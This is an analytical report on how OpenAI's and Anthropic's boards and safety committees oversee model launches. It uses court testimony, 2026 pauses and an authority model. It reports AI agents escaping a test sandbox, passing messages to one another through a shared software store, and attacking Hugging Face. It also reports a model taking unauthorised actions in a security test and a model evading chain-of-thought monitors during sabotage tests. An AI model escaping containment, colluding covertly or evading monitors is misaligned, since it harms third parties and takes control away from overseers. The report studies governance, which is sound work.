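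The reasons for a delay matter because a delay to finish a late report is much less impressive than one because a model was helping testers design a weapon. It would also be useful to know whether the company fixed the problem or just waited until the committee stopped objecting.

A well-known delay could be one of the two. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the company's first open-weight models in years to allow further safety tests. OpenAI released them on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. But Altman announced the delay as the company's decision and did not mention a request from the SSC, so on the public evidence it counts only as a management decision.

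Kolter also testified too early to cover the most serious events of 2026. He spoke two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and before the company's pauses that summer. OpenAI later said that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the break-in, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier failures of the test environment, when the committee might have stopped the work.

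### The delays nobody ordered

The informal delays may be the more important part of Kolter's evidence. He counted two formal requests but said that a question had the same effect on "many" occasions.

The Preparedness Framework allows the chief executive to launch a model while the SSC is still waiting for an answer. If launches slipped while staff gathered data for the committee, somebody at OpenAI chose to wait, and the committee had more practical influence than the framework alone would give it, at least on those occasions.

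Still, executives can more easily stop waiting for the SSC if waiting is a courtesy than if the SSC has a right to it. Suppose the SSC asks for another test of Heron five days before launch, and the test takes two weeks. If the company usually waits, Heron comes out nine days late and nobody has refused anything. But if a competitor has just launched a similar model, the chief executive might decide to release Heron before the results are in. The committee would then have to make a formal request or let the matter go.

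Some of these delays may have had little to do with the committee's judgment. For example, a director can ask for a missing page that busy staff take a week to find. Kolter did not give a number for "many" or say how many of the questions uncovered a problem.

Any delay by the SSC should also apply to Microsoft. Earlier on the day Kolter testified, Altman told the court that Microsoft can commercialise OpenAI's research only to the extent that OpenAI does so itself or with other partners. If OpenAI holds something back for safety reasons, he said, "Microsoft doesn't get that either." If he is right, Microsoft could not repeat its 2022 test of GPT-4 in India.

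### What Kolter had said before the trial

Six months earlier, in November 2025, Kolter had told the Associated Press that the committee could request delays until the company had put certain protections in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. He also said its remit covered the effects of chatbots on people's mental health as well as catastrophic risks.

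The two statements are compatible. A director who keeps committee business confidential gives the same answer whether the number of delays is zero, two or ten. But the public learned the number only because Musk sued OpenAI and the company wanted to defend its safety record in court. Confidentiality has a legitimate purpose, since staff may speak more frankly to a committee that will not repeat what they say. Publishing only the number of delays, a year later, seems unlikely to make staff less frank.

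The SSC has twice asked for a delay and got it, so the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page marking the first anniversary of the restructuring, understates the committee's role when it grants only that the SSC "technically exists on paper". The page's doubts about how much a handful of part-time directors can do, which it repeats from *Not For Private Gain*, are better supported.

### The report that could fill the gaps

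The agreements with the attorneys general require OpenAI's for-profit company to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report was due about a year later. OpenAI had not published one by early September 2026, when Not For Private Gain reviewed its compliance, and none appears to have come out since.

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to disclose when and how the SSC had delayed models or demanded extra safeguards. It also asked how the committee learned of safety incidents, whether it had any say in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and how much money and staff it had. OpenAI could answer most of this in a page. However, the agreements require the report to demonstrate progress towards the mission, which is loose enough that OpenAI could comply without mentioning the SSC.

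The company that the committee oversees will write the report. Anthropic's arrangement is slightly better, because the LTBT's trustees write the closing commentary in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026).

Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies do not have to disclose much.

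### No reversal on record at OpenAI

OpenAI's framework has let the board reverse the executives' decisions since December 2023. There is no public sign that the board has used this right on a model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, but nothing suggests that the board ordered it to.

OpenAI's directors took their most drastic step on 17 November 2023, when they dismissed Altman. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust had prompted the dismissal, not concerns about AI safety.

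In this episode, the directors changed who ran the company but did not order it to hold back or withdraw a model. It is therefore poor evidence of a board trying to stop dangerous AI, though people sometimes cite it that way. The directors complained partly that they had not been kept informed, and the best-known example concerned a product they could have stopped if they had known about it.

### How the board learned of ChatGPT

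OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, who was a director at the time of the launch, first said publicly in 2024 that the board had not known about it in advance and had learned of it on Twitter. She gave a similar account under oath at the 2026 trial.

OpenAI treated the launch of ChatGPT as minor, presenting it as a free "research preview" for collecting feedback. It built ChatGPT on a series of models that had finished training early that year. Altman has not accepted that he misled the directors. He testified that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings, though he was speaking about his dealings with the directors in general, not just about ChatGPT.

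Both accounts can be true. An executive who expects a modest experiment may honestly think it isn't worth a call to the board. OpenAI had not yet published any framework that required it to notify the directors, so the executives broke no public rule on notification. The board had about as much legal power over a launch as a board can have, and could have postponed ChatGPT with a single vote, but on Toner's evidence it had no opportunity to do so before the launch.

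The board could still have withdrawn ChatGPT the next day, but no account suggests that it tried. Altman announced within a week that ChatGPT had passed a million users. By then, withdrawing it would have required a public explanation, whereas a phone call would have been enough to postpone the release on 29 November.

Notice might well have changed nothing, since directors might not have objected to a chat interface for a model much like those OpenAI already sold to developers. But the episode is a good reason not to let executives alone decide which launches are big enough to report. OpenAI's executives probably sincerely thought this one was minor, and it became the most consequential product launch in the company's history.

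### Has anyone at Anthropic objected?

There is no public record of Anthropic's board or the LTBT refusing, delaying or objecting to a model. There is also no sign that they have had to vote on a Risk Report, a periodic assessment that needs their joint approval if it relies heavily on comparison with competitors' models.

This proves little about what happens in private. The trust does not have to make public filings about its governing agreement, as loops points out. A trustee could have persuaded the chief executive to delay a worrying model without anyone outside knowing. Anthropic calls the trust a check, but it has not published an example of the trust acting as one in a particular release.

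Anthropic's procedures also give the directors few occasions to object. They usually receive a Risk Report after the executives have approved it. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen anything in the company's prospectus that explicitly requires deferring to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

An objection would sometimes also conflict with the company's strategy. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. On that reading, trustees who wanted to hold back one important model would be asking the executives to do what they have told investors they don't plan to do. The trustees could still be right, but it would be harder for them to speak up.

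The trust has used its power to choose directors, though it has not publicly removed any. Its choices may affect many later launches, but they are not decisions about specific launches.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November will make it easier to see when a director resigns over a disagreement. American securities rules generally require a listed company to report a director's resignation within four business days, and to describe the disagreement if the director left because of one that the executives knew about. A resignation over Heron would therefore appear in the public record, but the objections of a director who argued against Heron, lost and stayed probably would not.

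### Approving the rules

Anthropic's board has a much longer record of approving changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Eight new versions took effect between October 2024 and July 2026. Each needed the board's approval, so the board approved all eight if Anthropic followed its own rules. No refusal is publicly known.

These votes show that the board is active, but they are not evidence that it restrains launches. The directors presumably approved the February 2026 rewrite, using their strongest formal right under the policy to give up advance notice of individual models. They may have thought they would learn more from a thorough report every few months than from a hurried note before each launch.

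At OpenAI, it is unclear whether the SSC or anyone else outside management approved the current Preparedness Framework.

### The known uses

The table covers the rights that the two companies' boards and related bodies hold over models, and the power to change the rules or the directors. "None known" means there is no public record of the right or power being used.

| Right | Holder | Known use | Quality of the evidence |
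|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | OpenAI's SSC | Two formal requests by May 2026 | Strong that they happened, from the chair's sworn testimony; no models, dates, reasons or lengths |
| Asking for information | OpenAI's SSC | "Many" requests that delayed models | The same testimony, but with no number and no examples |
| Halting a release under the 2025 agreements | OpenAI's SSC | None known, unless one of the two delays came after October 2025 | Weak, because the contract and the committee's records are private |
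| Reversal | OpenAI's board | None known | Weak, because board minutes are private, though the reversal of a major launch would be hard to hide |
| Notification before a launch | OpenAI's board | Directors not told of ChatGPT in 2022, before any published right to notice | Fairly strong: a director's sworn testimony; Altman denies trying to deceive the board |
| Review before release | Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board | Reviewed GPT-4 Turbo; Microsoft bypassed it in India | Sworn testimony for both, with details of the India test from journalists' sources |
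| General power to stop a launch | Anthropic's board | None known | Weak, because board minutes are private |
| Approval of certain Risk Reports | Anthropic's board and the LTBT | None known | Weak; the right applies only in one unusual situation |
| Approval of changes to the RSP | Anthropic's board | Eight versions from October 2024 to July 2026 | Good, but inferred from the company's rules and not from minutes |
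| Electing and removing directors | LTBT | Three seats filled by October 2026; no removal known | Strong, because the board's membership is public |

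## Who decided the pauses and withheld releases of 2026?

As far as the public record shows, executives and safety staff decided when to pause training and withhold models in 2026. That year, OpenAI paused training twice, released its Astra model two days after designating it Critical, and held back Astra's successor. No public account describes its board or its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as making any of these decisions. In July, the SSC did oversee the review of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic also paused some training and restricted its Mythos 5 model, but the public record doesn't show what it told its directors or the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

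| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who is publicly connected with it | Part played by the board, SSC or LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to chosen partners | The company | None known |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its review of the Hugging Face attack | The company and outside advisers | SSC oversees the review and receives briefings |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses work on Astra that lacks stricter controls | The company, which told the White House | None known |
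| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist, and Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research | None known |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run | The company | None known |
| 1 September | Anthropic's own training pauses become public | The company | None known |
| 1 and 3 September | OpenAI designates Astra Critical, then releases it | The company | None known |
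| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training again | The company | None known |
| 28 September | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems, and unnamed researchers | None known |

The people in the third column explained a decision or raised concerns, but that doesn't prove they made the decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate.

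The SSC may have acted without OpenAI saying so publicly. Its two formal delays became public only when its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court. But OpenAI has mentioned the committee's role in other cases, including for the o1 model in 2024 and after the Hugging Face attack. The August and September announcements don't mention the committee, which is slight evidence that it was not central to those decisions.

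The pauses are also a poor test of a board's power, because directors have nothing to overrule when executives stop work themselves. Decisions to go ahead are a better test. OpenAI made four important ones: it resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, restarted its largest run on 28 August, released Astra on 3 September and ended the second pause on 1 October.

### Did the SSC know about the earlier failures?

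In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking problems escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions. The company had received warnings for weeks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first note for other agents in a shared software store on 12 May, and an agent reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May.

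When the agents overloaded the store and it crashed in early July, the people leading the response had not been told that the agents had been using it as a message board. They removed exposed credentials, had the store rebuilt and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. On 11 July the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI did not connect them with that attack until 20 July.

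The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that the SSC was overseeing the review and that staff were "regularly briefing" it on new infrastructure controls, which were slowing research. A week later, OpenAI added that it would go through the finished review with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Both statements concern only events after the attack.

The SSC is very unlikely to have understood the danger beforehand, since the staff leading the response did not. But somebody could have told the committee in May that agents had reached the internet, or on 5 July that the company had opened a security incident. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone did, and quoted an OpenAI employee's admission that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

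OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed its part in the attack, describes pausing internal access to another model, which was trained for long tasks. The model had failed in new ways that tests before internal deployment had missed. A committee that heard about both cases might have seen a pattern that neither team could see alone, though this is easier to say in hindsight.

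Kolter's right to see what the for-profit company's directors see would not have helped much, because this warning had not even reached the incident's leaders. Directors also had fewer sources of separate advice that month. On 11 July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the head of safety's role.

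Two senators have since asked for more information. Richard Blumenthal's questions covered previous containment failures, according to TechSpot, and he wanted answers by 24 September. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Josh Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once researchers knew the agents had gone rogue. The answers could establish what OpenAI's managers knew, but what the SSC knew will stay unclear unless somebody asks about it specifically.

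If the SSC had known on 5 July, it would have had about three days to act before the agents got back online. It would also have had to claim authority over a test, although the restructuring agreements clearly let it halt only releases.

### The August pauses

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack. It announced this the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The public does not know whether OpenAI's own directors were told.

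OpenAI's announcement of 18 August covered a wider pause, the two-week halt to reinforcement learning. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI described the halt in the past tense, so outsiders seem to have learned of it when it was over or nearly over. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold.

Pachocki and Glaese explained the changes to reporters. "We have put in place requirements and expectations for safe development," Glaese said, as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI reported that the requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

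This is decent evidence that OpenAI's managers will accept a real loss without a public order from the board. They had just suffered an embarrassing breach, though, and they kept control of the timetable. The company restarted the largest run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold. OpenAI said the new requirements were in place by then, but did not say who had checked them or approved the restart.

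### How could Astra be Critical before the framework had Critical safeguards?

The Critical threshold depends only on what a model can do, so OpenAI could find that Astra had crossed it without having decided which safeguards such a model needed. OpenAI had intended to add those safeguards to the framework before any model crossed the threshold, but Astra crossed it before OpenAI had done so.

The framework's halt rule, which stops development until OpenAI has specified adequate controls, was supposed to cover this gap. The partial pause of 7 August can be read as compliance for two reasons. OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical, only that it might be. And the rule requires the company to specify controls, which it did that day, at least in outline.

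Both arguments seem consistent with the wording, and treating a model as dangerous before being certain is better than waiting. But under these arguments the halt rule would rarely apply. On 1 September OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical and, in the same post, declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The rule was written for a model that is Critical and lacks adequate safeguards, and Astra was never officially in that position.

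The directors also had no standard to apply, because OpenAI's management wrote the requirements for Critical safeguards after it had seen Astra, and then judged that the model met them. If OpenAI had written those requirements in 2025, a member of the SSC could have compared Astra with the list and asked about anything missing. The SSC might have approved the requirements privately, but OpenAI did not mention this in its announcements about Astra.

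On the stronger reading of the SSC's contract, no launch can proceed without the committee's approval, so either the SSC approved Astra's release or OpenAI broke the contract. On the weaker reading, the release could proceed unless the committee stopped it. It is disappointing that nobody outside OpenAI can tell which happened, because Astra was the first Critical model OpenAI had released.

### Did the safeguards meet the bar?

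OpenAI's case rests on two claims: that criminals would find it hard to misuse Astra, and that Astra was unlikely to misbehave unprompted.

To test for misuse, OpenAI tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, letting through about one in twelve. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that took part in the Hugging Face attack, refused 59%. Besides the model's own refusals, OpenAI had other safeguards, including automated filters, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions.

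To test for misbehaviour, OpenAI took the hardest problems from the July evaluation and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is the most relevant result OpenAI published, because the test imitates the failure that had just occurred. However, OpenAI had trained Astra to respect such boundaries, and a model that avoids a familiar kind of trap can still fail on an unfamiliar one.

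OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there, and when testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the monitors. But OpenAI said that these results came from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety rules less often overall.

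Not For Private Gain's reply, written before OpenAI published that overview, was mostly about procedure. It argued that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards "at the moment of need" after promising in the framework to set them in advance. It also warned of a rumour that OpenAI had accepted weaker monitoring in exchange for a smarter and cheaper model. The overview confirmed that monitoring had become harder, but did not confirm that OpenAI had made this trade.

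The procedural complaint is right, but it doesn't show that Astra was unsafe to release. Safeguards added late can still work, and OpenAI's test results are stronger evidence than anything the critics could offer. But the results are OpenAI's own, from tests it chose, and the company had a valuable product waiting for release. It withheld the detailed evidence until launch day, so independent experts had no chance to examine the full case and persuade the SSC to wait.

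### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

According to OpenAI's November account, the second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The public heard about it later that week. An Associated Press story, carried by KQED as *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, put the decision within hours of OpenAI's disclosure on Friday 25 September that it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on federal websites that summer. If the November account is right, training had already been paused for about five days by then.

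OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left that judgment to the company. It could have required the SSC's agreement before restarting, but there is no public sign that it did. Training resumed after 1 October.

During the pause, OpenAI also announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had raised the security concerns behind the delay. Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks. That persistence is useful to customers, but it was also one of the causes of the July attack, when agents kept working on problems they could not solve.

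This looks like a good example of the ordinary process working. Staff found a problem, a safety executive explained it under her own name, and the company held back a new model. The company had a reason to look careful, since AI executives were to meet President Trump the next day, but the concern was specific, and delaying a model three weeks after releasing its predecessor seems too expensive to have been just for show.

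Paul Christiano joined the SSC on 9 September, after Astra's release and before both of these decisions. No public evidence connects him with either decision.

### Anthropic's restrictions

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it limited the model to a group of partners and presented the decision as its own. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the trustees may well have known about it, but neither had to agree. Later that month, the government brought about the model's full withdrawal.

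Anthropic's position on pausing shifted over the summer. In mid-August, after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Fortune, 2026). The pauses followed two incidents reported in late July. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

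The two statements may be compatible. Anthropic told Axios that it had paused only "some training environments", to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)). But if the pauses began soon after the incidents, some training had probably already stopped when the company explained why it did not need a pause like OpenAI's.

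An outsider could not have known that in August. The trustees should have known, because Anthropic has promised to brief them on training runs, and an honest briefing could hardly omit a stoppage of several weeks. The directors had a firmer right to prompt notice, but only if the company confirmed that an incident had breached the RSP and posed a material safety risk. Anthropic does not appear to have said whether either incident met that test, or what it told the trustees or the directors. It did agree to an independent review with METR, which had also examined OpenAI's incident.

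A trustee worried about safety would have had little reason to oppose these cautious decisions. The restarts deserve more attention than the pauses, as they do at OpenAI, and Anthropic has not said publicly who approved the restarts.

### California's suit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). As reported, the allegation concerns how the company built and tested its models, not whether the SSC failed. California could prove it without showing what any director knew.

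The case could still be relevant to the board. If the attack was foreseeable, the people most likely to have been able to foresee it are the team that saw the warning signs in late May and the staff who let the tests resume in July. A court examining those weeks would cover the period in which it is unclear what the SSC knew. Emails and committee papers could become public, as the SSC's two delays did during Elon Musk's lawsuit, or this case could settle first.

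### Who reviews a model now?

OpenAI has changed its procedures at three points in a model's life, and most of the new authority has gone to executives.

On 28 September, OpenAI published training guidelines that require staff to write a safety case, a structured argument that a run is safe enough, before starting or continuing frontier reinforcement learning. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest account of who reviews the case. A colleague first looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

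These executives in effect hold an approval right, since they must all consent to the run. This is a large improvement on July, when tests could resume because nobody had recognized a reason to stop them. The main weakness is that the reviewers are all managers who presumably answer, directly or indirectly, to a chief executive who wants better models. Two of the three posts named are also on the research side. OpenAI tries to counter this by judging the senior leader in charge of a run on its safety case in performance reviews.

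The SSC has a smaller role. OpenAI's guidelines let internal oversight bodies such as the SSC see the safety cases, and give auditors enough access to check them. That would let a director read the argument for a run and the strongest case against it, which is far more than the Preparedness Framework guarantees. But the SSC has to seek out the safety cases itself, and access alone does not oblige anyone to wait for its opinion. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

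OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation with Astra that can block a model before staff start using it. In November it described a required review when a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The executives who can veto training would be natural reviewers at those stages, but the September guidelines give them that power only over training. The chief executive still makes the final decision on a public release, and the SSC can still halt it.

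OpenAI can also carry out a decision to stop much faster than before. A central system can now end a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If the SSC ordered a halt and the executives obeyed, nearly all the delay would come from informing the directors and getting them to agree.

What the SSC learns depends on what staff are willing to write down and pass on. In October, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the SSC and the SAG, among others. One had co-led the safety cases programme, and another had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts. They were describing their own dismissals, and OpenAI may have had reasons they did not accept. But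 if they are even partly right about the fear, the most serious problems could be missing from the safety cases even if the SSC has full access to them.

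## What does a rarely used power tell us?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has made two known formal requests to delay a model, and Anthropic's board and trustees have made none. Such a low count has at least three possible explanations. Executives may bring the board only safe proposals, directors may not hear about dangerous ones, or directors may hear about them and let them through. The board has failed in the last two cases but not in the first, and an outsider can't tell from the count alone which case applies.

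### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and depends on who has the information. A board that can overrule the chief executive has formal authority over a launch, but if the directors know too little to disagree, the chief executive has the real authority.

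In their model, an agent proposes projects to a principal, who has formal authority. A board and its managers are one of their own examples. The projects might be different ways of releasing Heron, such as a general release or one limited to security firms. At first neither side knows how good each project is, but both can spend effort finding out. The model uses these symbols:

- B is the board's gain from the project it likes best, and b is the manager's gain from the project the manager likes best.
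- E is the probability that the board becomes informed, and e is the probability that the manager does.
- α is the fraction of B that the board can expect from the manager's favourite project, and β is the fraction of b that the manager can expect from the board's favourite. The closer these are to 1, the more the two sides' interests agree.

When the board holds formal authority, the payoffs are:

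- Board: EB + (1 − E)eαB, less its cost of getting informed
- Manager: Eβb + (1 − E)eb, less the manager's cost of getting informed

With probability E, the board is informed and chooses its favourite project. With probability (1 − E)e, only the manager is informed. The board then accepts the manager's proposal, because it expects to gain from it and might choose worse alone. If neither is informed, the company does nothing and the board and manager both get zero.

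Suppose, using invented numbers, that B = 100, b = 10, E = 0.2 and e = 0.9. Each side gains only from its own favourite, and the two favourites coincide 60% of the time, so α and β are both 0.6. Before subtracting the costs of getting informed, the board's payoff is 20 + 43.2 = 63.2 and the manager's is 1.2 + 7.2 = 8.4.

This board has the last word on every decision, but in effect it makes only 20% of them and the manager makes 72%. In the other 8%, nothing happens. The manager proposes something an informed board would reject in 36% of cases (0.9 × 0.4), but the board rejects a proposal in only 7.2% of all cases.

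The manager also has a reason to keep the board poorly informed. If clearer reports raised E from 0.2 to 0.4, the board's payoff would rise to 72.4, but the manager's would fall to 7.8. In this model, a manager gains from a better-informed board only if β is greater than e. A manager who knows a lot and often disagrees with the board does better by telling it less, so a board's power to overrule managers can make them less willing to inform it.

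Closer supervision has a drawback for the board too, because managers who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects. If e fell to 0.7 as E rose to 0.4, the board's payoff would be only 65.2, and it would lose most of the gain from being better informed. A patient board may therefore let small disagreements pass and save its objections for important ones. The count of objections would again be low, but the directors would know what they were allowing.

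Aghion and Tirole show that superiors lose real authority when they supervise too many activities or have to decide quickly. Directors who get involved only once the annual report reaches them, for example, usually have to approve it. A committee that receives Heron's safety file three days before launch is in much the same position.

Aghion and Tirole's model assumes that the manager's favourite project is, at worst, useless to the board, so an uninformed board approves whatever the manager proposes. This assumption fits AI badly because releasing a dangerous AI model could be much worse than releasing nothing. Aghion and Tirole point out that when a project could be that harmful, even an uninformed board can refuse to approve it until the manager proves that it is not. This works only if the board can verify the proof, and it works better with an approval right than with a right of reversal.

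A right of reversal should also produce fewer interventions than an approval right, even if the directors are just as well informed and brave. Suppose withdrawing Heron after launch would cost the company 50 in refunds and broken contracts. A board that would gain 30 from the withdrawal leaves the model on sale, and one that would gain 80 withdraws it. With an approval right, the board could have refused the launch in both cases.

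### Two interventions in thirty launches

The count alone cannot settle the matter, because different combinations of factors can produce the same number of interventions. Suppose a company makes n launches, and a share q of them deserve an objection. Let d be the chance that the board learns of the problem in such a launch, and a the chance that it then acts. The expected number of interventions is n × q × d × a.

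The numbers in the table are illustrative and do not describe any real company. All three boards consider thirty launches.

| Situation | q | d | a | Expected interventions | Bad launches that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful executives | 0.07 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Uninformed board | 0.67 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.0 | 18 |
| Timid board | 0.35 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 8 |

The two boards have intervened equally often, but the first company has an excellent record and the second has released eighteen models it should have held back.

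A board that is willing to intervene could also go many launches without doing so by chance. If it had a 5% chance of intervening in each launch, it would go thirty launches without intervening about one time in five. The absence of any known objection from Anthropic's board is therefore weak evidence that it would never object.

The formula also wrongly treats all launches as alike. The board may be least likely to learn about the worst problems, because the staff who report to it may not have recognised them. OpenAI's incident team, for example, did not understand what the company's agents were doing before the Hugging Face attack.

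Better evidence would come from the launches that the board allowed. Suppose independent experts examined five of the twenty-eight, chosen at random, and judged whether each deserved an objection given what the company knew at the time. If the executives were careful, the experts would find nothing wrong. If the board was uninformed, eighteen of the twenty-eight were bad launches, and the chance that all five were fine would be about 1 in 400. The main difficulty would be getting the experts to ignore what happened after each launch.

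That would distinguish careful executives from a failing board, but not an uninformed board from a timid one. Telling those two apart would require comparing what staff knew with what was in the directors' papers. If the problem was missing from the papers, the board was not told enough. If it was there and the minutes show no objection, the directors probably chose not to act or did not understand what they had read.

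Public records can also miss interventions, and directors who rarely refuse a proposal aren't necessarily idle. At the Israeli companies that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied, four chief executives left during the sample period. The board had clearly forced out at least two of them, but public information didn't reveal this. These boards rarely voted against the chief executive, but in 63% of meetings they did at least one of the following: voted against the chief executive, asked for more information or took an initiative of their own.

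There is also some evidence that directors hold back. In a survey by PwC (2019), 43% of directors said it was difficult to voice a dissenting view in the boardroom. The survey was not about AI companies, and directors may dissent even when they find it difficult, but it would be optimistic to assume that a is close to 1.

### When executives expect an objection

A board can also change a launch without objecting to it, if executives adjust their proposal because they expect an objection. Political scientists have studied this effect in the US president's veto. The comparison with boards is reasonable because Cameron and McCarty (2004) count a subordinate's proposal to a superior, who may accept or reject it, as an example of veto bargaining.

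In *The Presidential Veto*, Cameron distinguishes the power to veto from actual vetoes. Congress may rewrite a bill to avoid a veto, so the power can affect legislation without being used. Actual vetoes often happen because Congress has misjudged what the president will accept. Presidents vetoed only about 2% of the bills Congress passed between 1945 and 1992, but the rate was as high as 20% for very important bills passed when the opposing party controlled Congress.

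The same thing could happen with Heron. Suppose the product team values a general release at 100, a limited release at 70 and a refusal at 0. The committee will always approve a limited release. If the team asks for a general release, there is a chance p that the committee notices the danger and refuses. Asking for a general release is therefore worth 100 × (1 − p) to the team on average, so it prefers the limited one once p is above 0.3. The table shows what would happen over thirty such launches.

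| Chance of refusal (p) | What the team proposes | Expected refusals | Risky general releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | General release | 0 | 30 |
| 0.1 | General release | 3 | 27 |
| 0.25 | General release | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 0.4 | Limited release | 0 | 0 |

A committee may record no refusals because it approves everything, or because the team takes it seriously enough to request only what it would approve. Refusals are most common when a committee is fairly alert but not alert enough to change what the team asks for. A rise in refusals could therefore mean that oversight is improving, and a later fall to zero could mean that it has improved further.

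This makes deterrence a convenient excuse, since a board that has never refused anything can always claim that executives feared it. Deterrence is also hard to measure. Cameron notes that there has never been a president without the veto power to compare with the others. AI companies' boards have different rights, but there are few such companies and they differ in many other ways.

Drafts can help show whether a rarely used power influences decisions. Cameron's content analysis of bills found that Congress often compromised after the president threatened a veto. The equivalent at an AI company would be a launch plan that became safer shortly after a director asked about it. If the plan changed before any director saw it, somebody would need to ask the team why, because its members may have been worried about the chief executive, a regulator or the danger itself.

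Executives who expect an objection could also rewrite their report to the board instead of changing the launch plan. That would reduce d, the chance that the board learns of the problem, without reducing the danger. A committee that has strong powers but gets its information only from management should worry about this.

Counting vetoes also treats them all as equally important. Most of Grover Cleveland's 304 first-term vetoes blocked benefits for individual veterans who did not qualify for them, and their combined effect was small. Similarly, a committee that delayed two minor models and allowed a dangerous flagship would have the same count as one that delayed two dangerous flagships.

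### The power to dismiss the chief executive

If an objection is ignored, the board's last resort is to replace the chief executive. The threat of dismissal therefore supports all of a board's other rights. OpenAI's board used this power in November 2023, when it dismissed its chief executive.

The board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He had not proposed it because it was "not feasible" until several directors had left and most of those remaining were not "obviously friendly with Sam".

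That year illustrates how little can be learned from counting how often a power is used. The board did not try to dismiss Altman, although at least one director thought dismissal might be justified. By the time the board dismissed him, its membership had changed, but he may have been behaving the same way as before.

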